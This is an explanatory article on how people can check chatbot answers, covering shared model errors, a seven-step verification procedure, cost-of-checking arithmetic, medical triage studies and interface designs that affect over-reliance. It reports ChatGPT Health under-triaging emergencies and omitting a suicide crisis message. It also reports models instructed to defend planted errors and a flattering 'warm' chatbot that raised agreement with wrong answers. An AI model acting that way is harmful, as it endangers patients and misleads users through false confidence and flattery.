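Some studies find much less overlap between models than Wu and Xiao did. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same error and found that a larger Llama model also repeated it on only 9.6% of them. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked other systems' work, and the three models' errors overlapped by only 16 to 21%. The studies count overlap differently, but the cause of the errors may also help explain the gap. If one model misremembers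 a fact, another may remember it correctly, whereas two models that see the same clause without its definition lack the same information.

Software can also use a second model without asking it for an answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) used one small model to measure how improbable another's answer was. If the first model wrongly writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a low probability for "1942" from the second model signals a possible error. On MMLU, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared whole replies instead. Even among the questions on which a model was most consistent, other models disagreed with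 its wrong answers more than with its right ones. The comparison was most informative when a question had a single correct answer.

### Supplying the missing definition

When a model lacks a definition, a warning sign can't supply it. Wu and Xiao added the source's definition to the made-up vocabulary questions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 70% to 97%. The definition fixed 209 errors and caused only 6 new ones. They also had the model write its own definition without seeing the source, as a cautious user might ask a chatbot to explain its terms first. Accuracy then reached only 71%, because those definitions fixed 86 errors and caused 79 new ones.

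Real contracts were harder. On 1,500 questions, the contract's definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%. It fixed 163 of the 320 errors but made 83 right answers wrong. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions. In others, the definition refers to another part of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a blacked-out exhibit. The Trademarks question already stated that the similar name wasn't in Exhibit A, but a distributor checking a real name would need the exhibit as well as the definition.

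## How should a user check an answer and decide whether to reject it?

A distributor who has both the definition and Exhibit A can settle the trademark question by reading them. Most users are in a worse position, because they have a fluent answer and don't know which document or fact decides the matter. A seven-step procedure can help them find out:

1. Write down your own view before you read the model's answer.
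2. List the facts that make this case unusual.
3. Give the model those facts, along with any contract, code or guideline that governs the case.
4. Have the model state the goal and its assumptions before it recommends anything.
5. Change one decisive fact and see whether the answer moves as it should.
6. Verify the deciding claim somewhere outside the model.
7. Accept, amend or reject the answer, or refer the question to an expert.

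Experiments directly support some of these steps, but the case for others is less direct. The list leaves out asking the same question again because the model will repeat a stable error. The procedure takes several minutes, so it isn't suited to trivial questions or emergencies. In an emergency, the user should call for help first.

### Form a view before reading the answer

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, student teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in written scenarios. Some judged each scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. Judging first made people more accurate, mainly when the recommendation was wrong. Those who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than people who had no AI.

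Participants in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* judged whether defendants were guilty. When the AI's assessment was wrong, people who had not yet seen it were right more often than people who had. A wrong assessment can therefore make people's judgements less accurate. This result doesn't show that judging first protects people once they see the advice, because the more accurate group had not seen it when they judged.

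Forming your own judgment before consulting the AI may lower accuracy when its advice is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors complex cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they wrote their own assessment before consulting the model, and 85% if they used the model from the start. The 3-point gap could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the model did 9 points better. The model alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), so most of its advice was good, and the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the advice is bad.

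The doctors who judged the case first also pasted their assessment into the chat. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but its analysis still seemed to draw on that view. A user should therefore write down their own view and keep it out of the prompt until the model has answered.

### List what is unusual and supply it

The list of unusual facts records how this case differs from a typical one. A user can notice these differences without knowing what follows from them, just as the owner of a building site can notice a river at the bottom of the garden without understanding foundations. For a contract, the list would include every familiar word that the document defines in its own way. For a patient, it might include a transplant or a two-hour journey to the nearest hospital.

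The list deals better with facts that nobody supplied than with the other two causes of context errors. But people may not recognise a fact as unusual, so it is worth asking the model which facts would change its recommendation.

The governing document also belongs in the prompt, because supplying missing definitions corrected many errors in Wu and Xiao's tests, though fewer with real contracts than with made-up vocabulary.

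In medicine, the missing facts are often measurements. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health tool that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variants. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

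The added findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% in cases with a single right level of care. When the tool was given only the symptoms of a man with a sore throat, it recommended more care than he needed in 13 of 16 responses. When it was also given his negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, it correctly told him to stay at home in every response.

The extra findings didn't help with emergencies. The tool recommended too little care in 47% of its responses when given symptoms alone and 56% when also given findings, a difference that could be due to chance. In borderline cases, adding that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Most of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable, but it seems sensible to give the model facts about the illness and leave out other people's guesses about it.

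### State the goal first, but distrust recipes

Supplying the facts doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, the independent researcher Heejin Jo put the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with various additions. One described the user and her Honda Civic, which was parked in the driveway. Another told the model to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. Jo then tested the same steps on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*.

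| Added to the question | Model | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| The role and the facts about the user and car | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| The role and the goal-first steps | Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| The role and the goal-first steps | Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 |
| The goal-first steps inside a long prompt, first version | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
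| The goal-first steps inside a long prompt, second version | Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

The steps helped much more than the facts alone. With the steps, Sonnet 4.5 described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 of its right answers, and in terms of the person in its three wrong ones.

The long prompt came from a commercial product that coaches people for job interviews. It had more than 60 lines, and Jo thinks instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial, the model began one reply with "Short answer: Walk", went through the steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive.

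That explanation is plausible, because every token a model writes affects the ones that follow. But Jo didn't remove the answer-first instructions to see whether accuracy recovered. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, which may have caused problems too. The follow-up didn't try the bare question on Sonnet 4.6, so we can't tell how much of the perfect score came from the steps. Both studies used one question and one family of models.

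These results suggest that a prompt recipe that works in an empty chat may fail in a company's assistant, where the user usually can't see the instructions surrounding the prompt.

Asking the model to state the goal is still worthwhile because the user can check it. If the stated goal is "to get to the car wash quickly", the user can see the mistake and correct it. The user should ask for the goal and assumptions first and the recommendation last, and shouldn't demand a short answer at the top.

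A pointed follow-up question can also help. After wrong answers, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected itself when it hadn't used the goal-first steps, but it corrected only two of the four wrong answers it gave after using them. However, the question reveals the answer, so only someone who has already noticed the mistake would think to ask it.

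### Change one fact

If a recommendation is based on the right facts, changing one of them should change the recommendation. The owner of the building site can run the same prompt twice, saying once that the site floods and once that it doesn't. If the model recommends the same foundation both times, it has probably ignored the flooding. A third version, which changes only the colour of the front door, should not change the recommendation.

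Researchers use the same idea to test models. Li, Zhang and colleagues exposed needless caution by changing a couch into a lamp, and the triage study contains a more serious example. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the description also included normal blood test results. Normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person safer, so the message should have appeared for both versions. A tester who saw only one version couldn't have known that the blood tests made the difference.

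Each version needs a new conversation, because a model's earlier answer can influence its next one. It also helps to run each version a few times, since a single changed answer may be due to random sampling.

The test works only if the user knows which way the answer should move, and it can't be used on questions that have no case-specific fact to change, such as what the capital of Australia is. A model can also adjust its answer correctly for the flooding and still get the depth of the foundation wrong.

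### Verify the claim that decides the matter

A long answer may depend on only one or two claims. The distributor's duty to report a name depends on whether Exhibit A includes it, and the choice of foundation may depend on the flood map. Checking those claims takes much less time than checking every sentence.

The evidence has to come from outside the model, such as a contract, a court's own record or a measurement. A second chatbot's answer is weaker evidence because it may share the error. A link in the answer helps only if the user opens it and finds the claim there.

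In the video experiment by Møller and colleagues, people who watched the relevant part of the video were mostly not misled, but many users skip this kind of check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment on shopping research in which people using an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. It also describes a study in which some participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

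### When is a check worth its cost?

Skipping a check can be the right decision. Suppose that an answer has a probability *p* of being right, that acting on a wrong answer causes a loss *L*, and that a check costs *C*. Acting without a check has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. If the check always finds the error in time, it is worth doing when

$$(1-p)\,L > C$$

With *p* = 0.95 and a check costing $150, the answer depends on the loss.

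| Loss if the answer is wrong | Expected loss without a check | Cost of the check | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $150 | Check |
| $500 | $25 | $150 | Act without checking |

The two choices cost the same when the loss is $3,000. For the $500 decision, a quicker check might still be worth its cost. A check that costs $5 and catches half of the errors would save $12.50 on average.

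Real checks also make mistakes in the other direction, by leading people to reject right answers. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that the check catches, *f* the share of right answers it wrongly rejects, and *G* the cost of losing a right answer. The check is then worth doing when

$$d\,(1-p)\,L - f\,p\,G > C$$

Suppose a wrong answer costs $5,000, again with *p* = 0.95 and a $150 check. A perfect check saves $250 on average, so it is worth doing. A check that catches 80% of wrong answers saves only $200. If it also rejects 10% of right answers, at $2,000 each, those rejections cost $190 on average. The remaining benefit is $10, which is less than the price of the check, so the user should look for a better check or act without one.

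Users rarely know *p* exactly, but they often don't need to. For the $20,000 decision, skipping the check makes sense only if the answer is more than 99.25% likely to be right. Few people could justify that much confidence in a chatbot's answer about an unusual case.

### The value of *p* has to fit the case

A model's average accuracy can be very different from its accuracy on a particular kind of case. Suppose the model is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%.

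If a wrong answer loses $500 and a check costs $150, a user who goes by the average would never check, because the expected loss is only $52.50. But for an unusual case, the expected loss is 0.6 × $500 = $300, twice the cost of the check. The totals below are for 100 answers and assume a perfect check.

| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
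| Nothing | $0 | $5,250 | $5,250 |
| Everything | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Only the ten unusual cases | $1,500 | $2,250 | $3,750 |

The list of unusual facts therefore also helps the user decide which answers to check.

The triage study shows how much accuracy can vary by type of case. When a case had a single correct triage level, ChatGPT Health chose it about 66% of the time overall. Its accuracy was 93% when the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks, but 48% when the patient needed emergency care and 35% when the patient could stay at home.

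Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) discusses models that learn from health records and generate possible futures for a patient. If 60 of 100 generated futures include a return to hospital, the model reports a risk of 60%, but that number may not match what happens to real patients. The piece recommends that developers report accuracy on rare and common events separately and check whether predicted risks match actual outcomes. A user would need the same kind of information to decide whether to trust an answer about an unusual case.

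### When the likeliest answer is the wrong one to act on

Even an answer that passes every check can lead to a bad decision. Suppose someone has chest pain, and a model correctly says that a strained muscle is the most likely cause, but there is a 5% chance of a heart attack. On an invented scale, missing a heart attack does 1,000 units of harm and a test does 10. Skipping the test then does 50 units of harm on average, so testing is the better choice even though the heart attack is unlikely.

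A patient can accept the model's diagnosis and still reject advice to go home. Suppose the chance of a heart attack is 5%, and we score the harm of missing one as 1,000 and the burden of a test as 10. Sending the patient home has an expected harm of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50. If the test always finds a heart attack in time to prevent the harm, the patient bears only the test's burden of 10. Testing is therefore better, even though 95 of every 100 patients tested won't have had a heart attack, and it remains better as long as the chance of a heart attack is above 1%.

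Similarly, in 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the right answer was to go to the emergency department at once. In one asthma case, its response identified a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but gave more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In borderline cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, it recommended the less urgent one 73% of the time. If a dangerous delay is worse than an unnecessary visit, that preference is a mistake even when the diagnosis is right.

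However, the 52% figure comes from 64 responses covering only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the tool on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it never recommended too little care in 128 responses.

The format of the test mattered too. The original prompt required the tool to answer with one of four letters and not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same emergency cases in several formats.

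| Wording of the case | Form of the reply | Replies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The low ratings in free text all came from replies that advised seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day. The graders, two language models, counted this advice as the 24-to-48-hour level. For the diabetic patient who reported only symptoms, the models typically advised measuring blood sugar and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient couldn't measure them. One doctor reviewed a sample of 23 replies, weighted towards difficult cases, and rated 20 as safe.

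Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text replies gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A patient who reads only "get seen today" would miss the condition that decides whether to go to the hospital now. The user should find out which condition applies, then act on it or tell the model the result.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that the tool is safe. They found no format that was reliably better. On an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, yet recommended emergency care all 25 times in its own words. One promising instruction was to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently the patient needed to be seen, the distinction in the chest pain example. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level in 90% of cases,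 compared with 74% to 87% in the other formats. That result comes from a single run.

Newer models still make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11.

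### Accept, amend, reject or refer

After checking, the user has four options.

| Decision | When it makes sense | At the building site |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The deciding claim holds, or a further check would cost more than it saves | The flood map shows that the site is dry |
| Amend | The advice is sound except for one condition | The plan works if the builder raises the floor |
| Reject | Outside evidence contradicts the deciding claim | The plan assumes dry ground, and the map shows regular floods |
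| Refer | The user can't check the claim, and a mistake would be expensive | The choice depends on a soil report that the owner can't interpret |

An expert's fee is another cost of checking. If the wrong foundation would cost £100,000 and an engineer who would certainly spot the mistake charges £1,000, hiring the engineer saves money on average whenever the remaining chance of error is above 1%. The delay caused by checking can also do harm, especially in medicine.

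If the model's answer differs from the view the user wrote down, the user has reason to check the answer, but not yet to reject it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Someone who simply rejects more advice may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 suggests how much users could lose by relying too little on AI. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the study's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of medical experts. It selects questions for the patient and tests to order, then updates its hypotheses as results arrive.

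According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's AI system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

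Suppose the system's 83% and the doctor's 36% applied to the same 100 hard cases. The system would be right and the doctor wrong in at least 47 cases, and the reverse would be true in at most 17. A doctor who always kept their own diagnosis would be right in 47 fewer cases than one who always accepted the system's.

That doesn't mean doctors should accept every diagnosis from the system, because the cases were simulated, the doctors worked alone and were not specialists, and the study didn't measure what happened to patients. MAI-DxO could request the facts it needed, whereas a chatbot often has only what the user thought to type. A user who knows something unusual about a case may judge it better than the model. For example, if the model is right on 40% of unusual building sites and an owner with local knowledge is right on 70%, always deferring to the model would give 30 fewer right answers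 per hundred sites.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors gained little from a capable model. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *The Decision to Verify* cites research in which some users hesitated to accept predictions much more accurate than people's own.

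Relying too little on the model may not explain the whole gap in the 2024 trial, because a doctor who asks a narrow question may never see the answer the model would have given to the full case. Everett and colleagues reused the trial's cases but had doctors paste each whole case into a custom model, which was set up to list five possible diagnoses and suggest next steps. The model alone scored 12 points higher than unaided doctors. Doctors who started with the model gained about 10 of those points, and those who wrote their own view first gained about 7.

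## Which interface designs make people examine AI advice?

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors saw the model's analysis from the start and others had to write their own assessment first. Outside experiments, the people who build the software usually choose which comes first. They also decide whether the answer comes with a reason or a link, and how confident or friendly it sounds.

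A design can reduce over-reliance by helping people tell wrong advice from right, or just by making them trust all advice less. To separate the two, take the share of right advice that people accept and subtract the share of wrong advice that they accept:

$$D = A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose people accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so *D*, the difference, is 20 points. A warning that lowers these figures to 70% and 50% reduces over-reliance, but *D* is still 20. If the figures instead fall to 88% and 50%, *D* rises to 38, and people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, combining pay with feedback raised *D* from 8 points to 34.

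### Making people answer first or wait

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a doctor's first impression. Researchers call these interruptions *cognitive forcing*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

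Of the experiment's three forcing designs, one showed the AI's suggestion only after people clicked a button, another only after they gave their own answer, and the third only after a 30-second wait with a message that the AI was processing the image. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table combines the results for each type of design. The second row is an estimate from the first and third, based on the AI being wrong on a quarter of the questions.

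| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

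Forcing cut the acceptance of wrong ingredients by 16 points, though people with no AI still did far better on those questions. *D* rose from about 8 points to 19, by the estimate in the second row. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have rejected slightly more of the right suggestions, which were three times as common as the wrong ones. If those estimates hold, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. But the estimated loss on right suggestions is small enough to be due to chance.

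The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably, so a plain delay may work about as well as making people commit to an answer.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, though, people found the forcing designs more complex but not reliably harder, and their trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower. The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations showing that people who liked or trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong.

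Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, only that group clearly improved on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. But both groups got much better at picking the ingredient to replace, by 21 points for those who enjoy effortful thinking and 17 for the others. The people who enjoy effortful thinking were also the ones who liked forcing less than immediate advice.

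Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Language models often produce a plan and a long draft, so there may be no single answer for a user to guess in advance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on this kind of output in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

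One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The study doesn't show that either question works better than a "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, and that group did accept the fewest faulty drafts. But the difference was statistically reliable only in comparison with the "what if" group, which accepted the most, and not with the control group. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group.

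The control group may also have been unusually careful. Everyone rated the draft before and after the forcing step, and the researchers offered a bonus for good feedback. An ordinary user who never has to rate a draft might benefit more from a question about it.

The questions did little harm. The groups didn't differ reliably in how often they rejected sound drafts or how much mental effort they reported. People found the "what if" question more helpful than the one about assumptions, although the "what if" group accepted more faulty drafts than any other group.

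### Explanations and sources

Most chatbots give reasons for their answers without being asked, and a user could notice when those reasons don't support the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether users do this in an experiment with 308 people and an invented assistant called Theta.

Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta answered four of them correctly, but the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate it was. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both the explanation and the links. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than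 its right ones.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | *D* | Time when right | Time when wrong | Rating of the justification when right (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 63 s | 53 s | 2.58 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 65 s | 63 s | 5.52 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 74 s | 83 s | 4.45 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 78 s | 86 s | 5.99 |

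Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase looks larger for right answers, but the paper reports no reliable difference. People rated the justifications for right answers (5.52) and wrong answers (5.51) almost equally, so the quality of the reasons gave them little help in spotting errors.

Showing sources, by contrast, lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. The difference between these two effects was statistically reliable, so this is one of the few designs with good evidence that it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People also rated answers with sources much higher than answers without them.

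The best combination depends on how often the model is right. The next table applies the same acceptance rates to a more accurate model.

| What came with the answer | People's accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 51.5% | 74.2% |

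Showing sources alone works best for the unreliable model. Once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, adding an explanation helps, because it leads people to accept more additional right answers than additional wrong ones. The calculation assumes that people don't adjust their trust as they learn how good the model is.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people clicked in only 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still gave the wrong answer most of the time, but they were right in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. They also took about twice as long over a question, and they may have been more careful anyway.

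The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Some participants took the presence of links as a sign of quality, so broken or irrelevant links could do harm. One participant wrote that answers with sources felt "more credible". When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

### Contradictions that people can see

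Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. On the Brazil question, Theta answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would give Brazil only about half of the total.

People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. That seems worth trying, since people usually accepted the answer even when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph. However, only three questions had contradictions, and the researchers didn't add or remove them, so something else about those questions may have made people suspicious. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject because of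 one.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, and ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant first accepted the answer, then found the mistake by checking the sources. Other participants became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer, even though it can repeat the same wrong answer.

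### When is an explanation worth reading?

An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. The bat-and-ball puzzle is an example, because anyone can check the answer by adding the two prices. An explanation of why a foundation suits a site is hard for the owner to check unless it includes something they can look up, such as the flood map.

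The same paper describes software that splits a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users can edit, which made the results easier to check and correct. Users accepted fewer wrong answers when shown part of a solution than when given no explanation, and fewer still when shown the complete solution.

Theta's explanations also lengthened its answers from a single sentence to a paragraph of up to 180 words, so some of the extra trust may have come from length alone. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people mistook length and fluency for accuracy. To separate length from content, an experiment would need to compare a short explanation with a longer one that adds no evidence.

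### Explanations that address the user's own answer

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's choice without addressing what the user was thinking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make.

The 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants more muscle and flexibility. A model of human choices predicted that many people would pick resistance training, while the AI recommended pilates. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The *contrastive* explanation was that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

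People who saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with a likely alternative, became better at making such choices on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations. Their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. People seemed to learn less when the alternative was random, but the difference was only marginally significant.

In another version, people made their own choice first, and the software compared it with the AI's. Learning and accuracy were about the same as when the software predicted their choice, but people felt less competent, less in control, and less connected to the AI. Predicting the user's choice therefore seems to avoid some of the annoyance of forcing people to choose first, at least for tasks where many people make the same mistake.

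Better skills should help people notice wrong advice, but a gain in learning doesn't prove that they reject more of it. A fact-checking experiment that the paper cites provides more direct evidence. People relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when it presented evidence both for and against a claim.

### How sure the answer sounds

To reduce misplaced trust, an interface can show when the AI is uncertain about a suggestion. One of the two immediate-advice designs in the meal experiment did this by displaying the AI's confidence as a percentage, but people did no better with this message than with the explanation alone.

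Kim and colleagues review several studies that highlighted uncertain passages in language models' answers or added phrases expressing doubt. Only some of these methods helped people rely on the model appropriately. *The Decision to Verify* describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which people answered medical questions using a model that expressed uncertainty, and could also search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with the AI were still less accurate than people without it.

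Expressing doubt can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model does it more often when it is wrong. For example, if people accept 90% of confident answers and 50% of doubtful ones, doubt spread evenly across right and wrong answers would lower acceptance of both equally.

| How often the model expresses doubt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
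| Never | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| On 40% of all answers, regardless of accuracy | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| On 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones | 82% | 66% | 16 |

In the second row, the user rejects more errors but is no better at recognising them. In Wu and Xiao's tests, stated confidence was about as uninformative as this for redefined words, so showing it for those words would have reduced trust without making people more selective.

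### Warmth when web search is one click away

A chatbot's tone can also affect whether people accept its answers, even when the tone carries no information about accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* tested this with 199 people and six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested right answers to three of the questions and wrong answers to the other three. Some participants saw a neutral version, while others saw one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

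Participants could open a web search with one click, or use any other source they liked. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the warm one roughly doubled the estimated odds that people would agree with its answer, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 66%. The effect was significant for wrong answers (*p* = 0.030) and almost as large for right answers, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). The researchers conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but it seems to make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which does harm when the chatbot is wrong and may help when it is right. Warmth had no clear effect on how often people gave the correct answer.

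Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it. Four of them disliked it.

Warmth also didn't change how often people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

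Visiting more websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which web pages disagree. For example, some pages say that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000, while the paper's answer is 2009. People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers recommend doing so. But these people did no better on the questions where they used more AI tools than usual, so their higher accuracy may reflect differences between people rather than a benefit from consulting a second AI.

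### Behaviour that goes with over-reliance

If checking depends so much on the person, software might help more by responding to what each user does. Liu and colleagues looked for useful signals by recording the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a version of GPT-4. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the model's answers, told it to defend them and measured how much they affected each person's final work.

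| Behaviour | People who relied on the errors more | People who relied on them less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three and sometimes edited them |
| Starting (article and trip) | Did not show this early reading pattern | Read the task before turning to the model |
| Consulting (ranking) | Returned to the model's answer for each item | Read the answer once, then ranked the items themselves |
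| Editing (article) | Scrolled broadly and pasted long passages at the end | Clicked on particular places and changed the text |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, questioned the model, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

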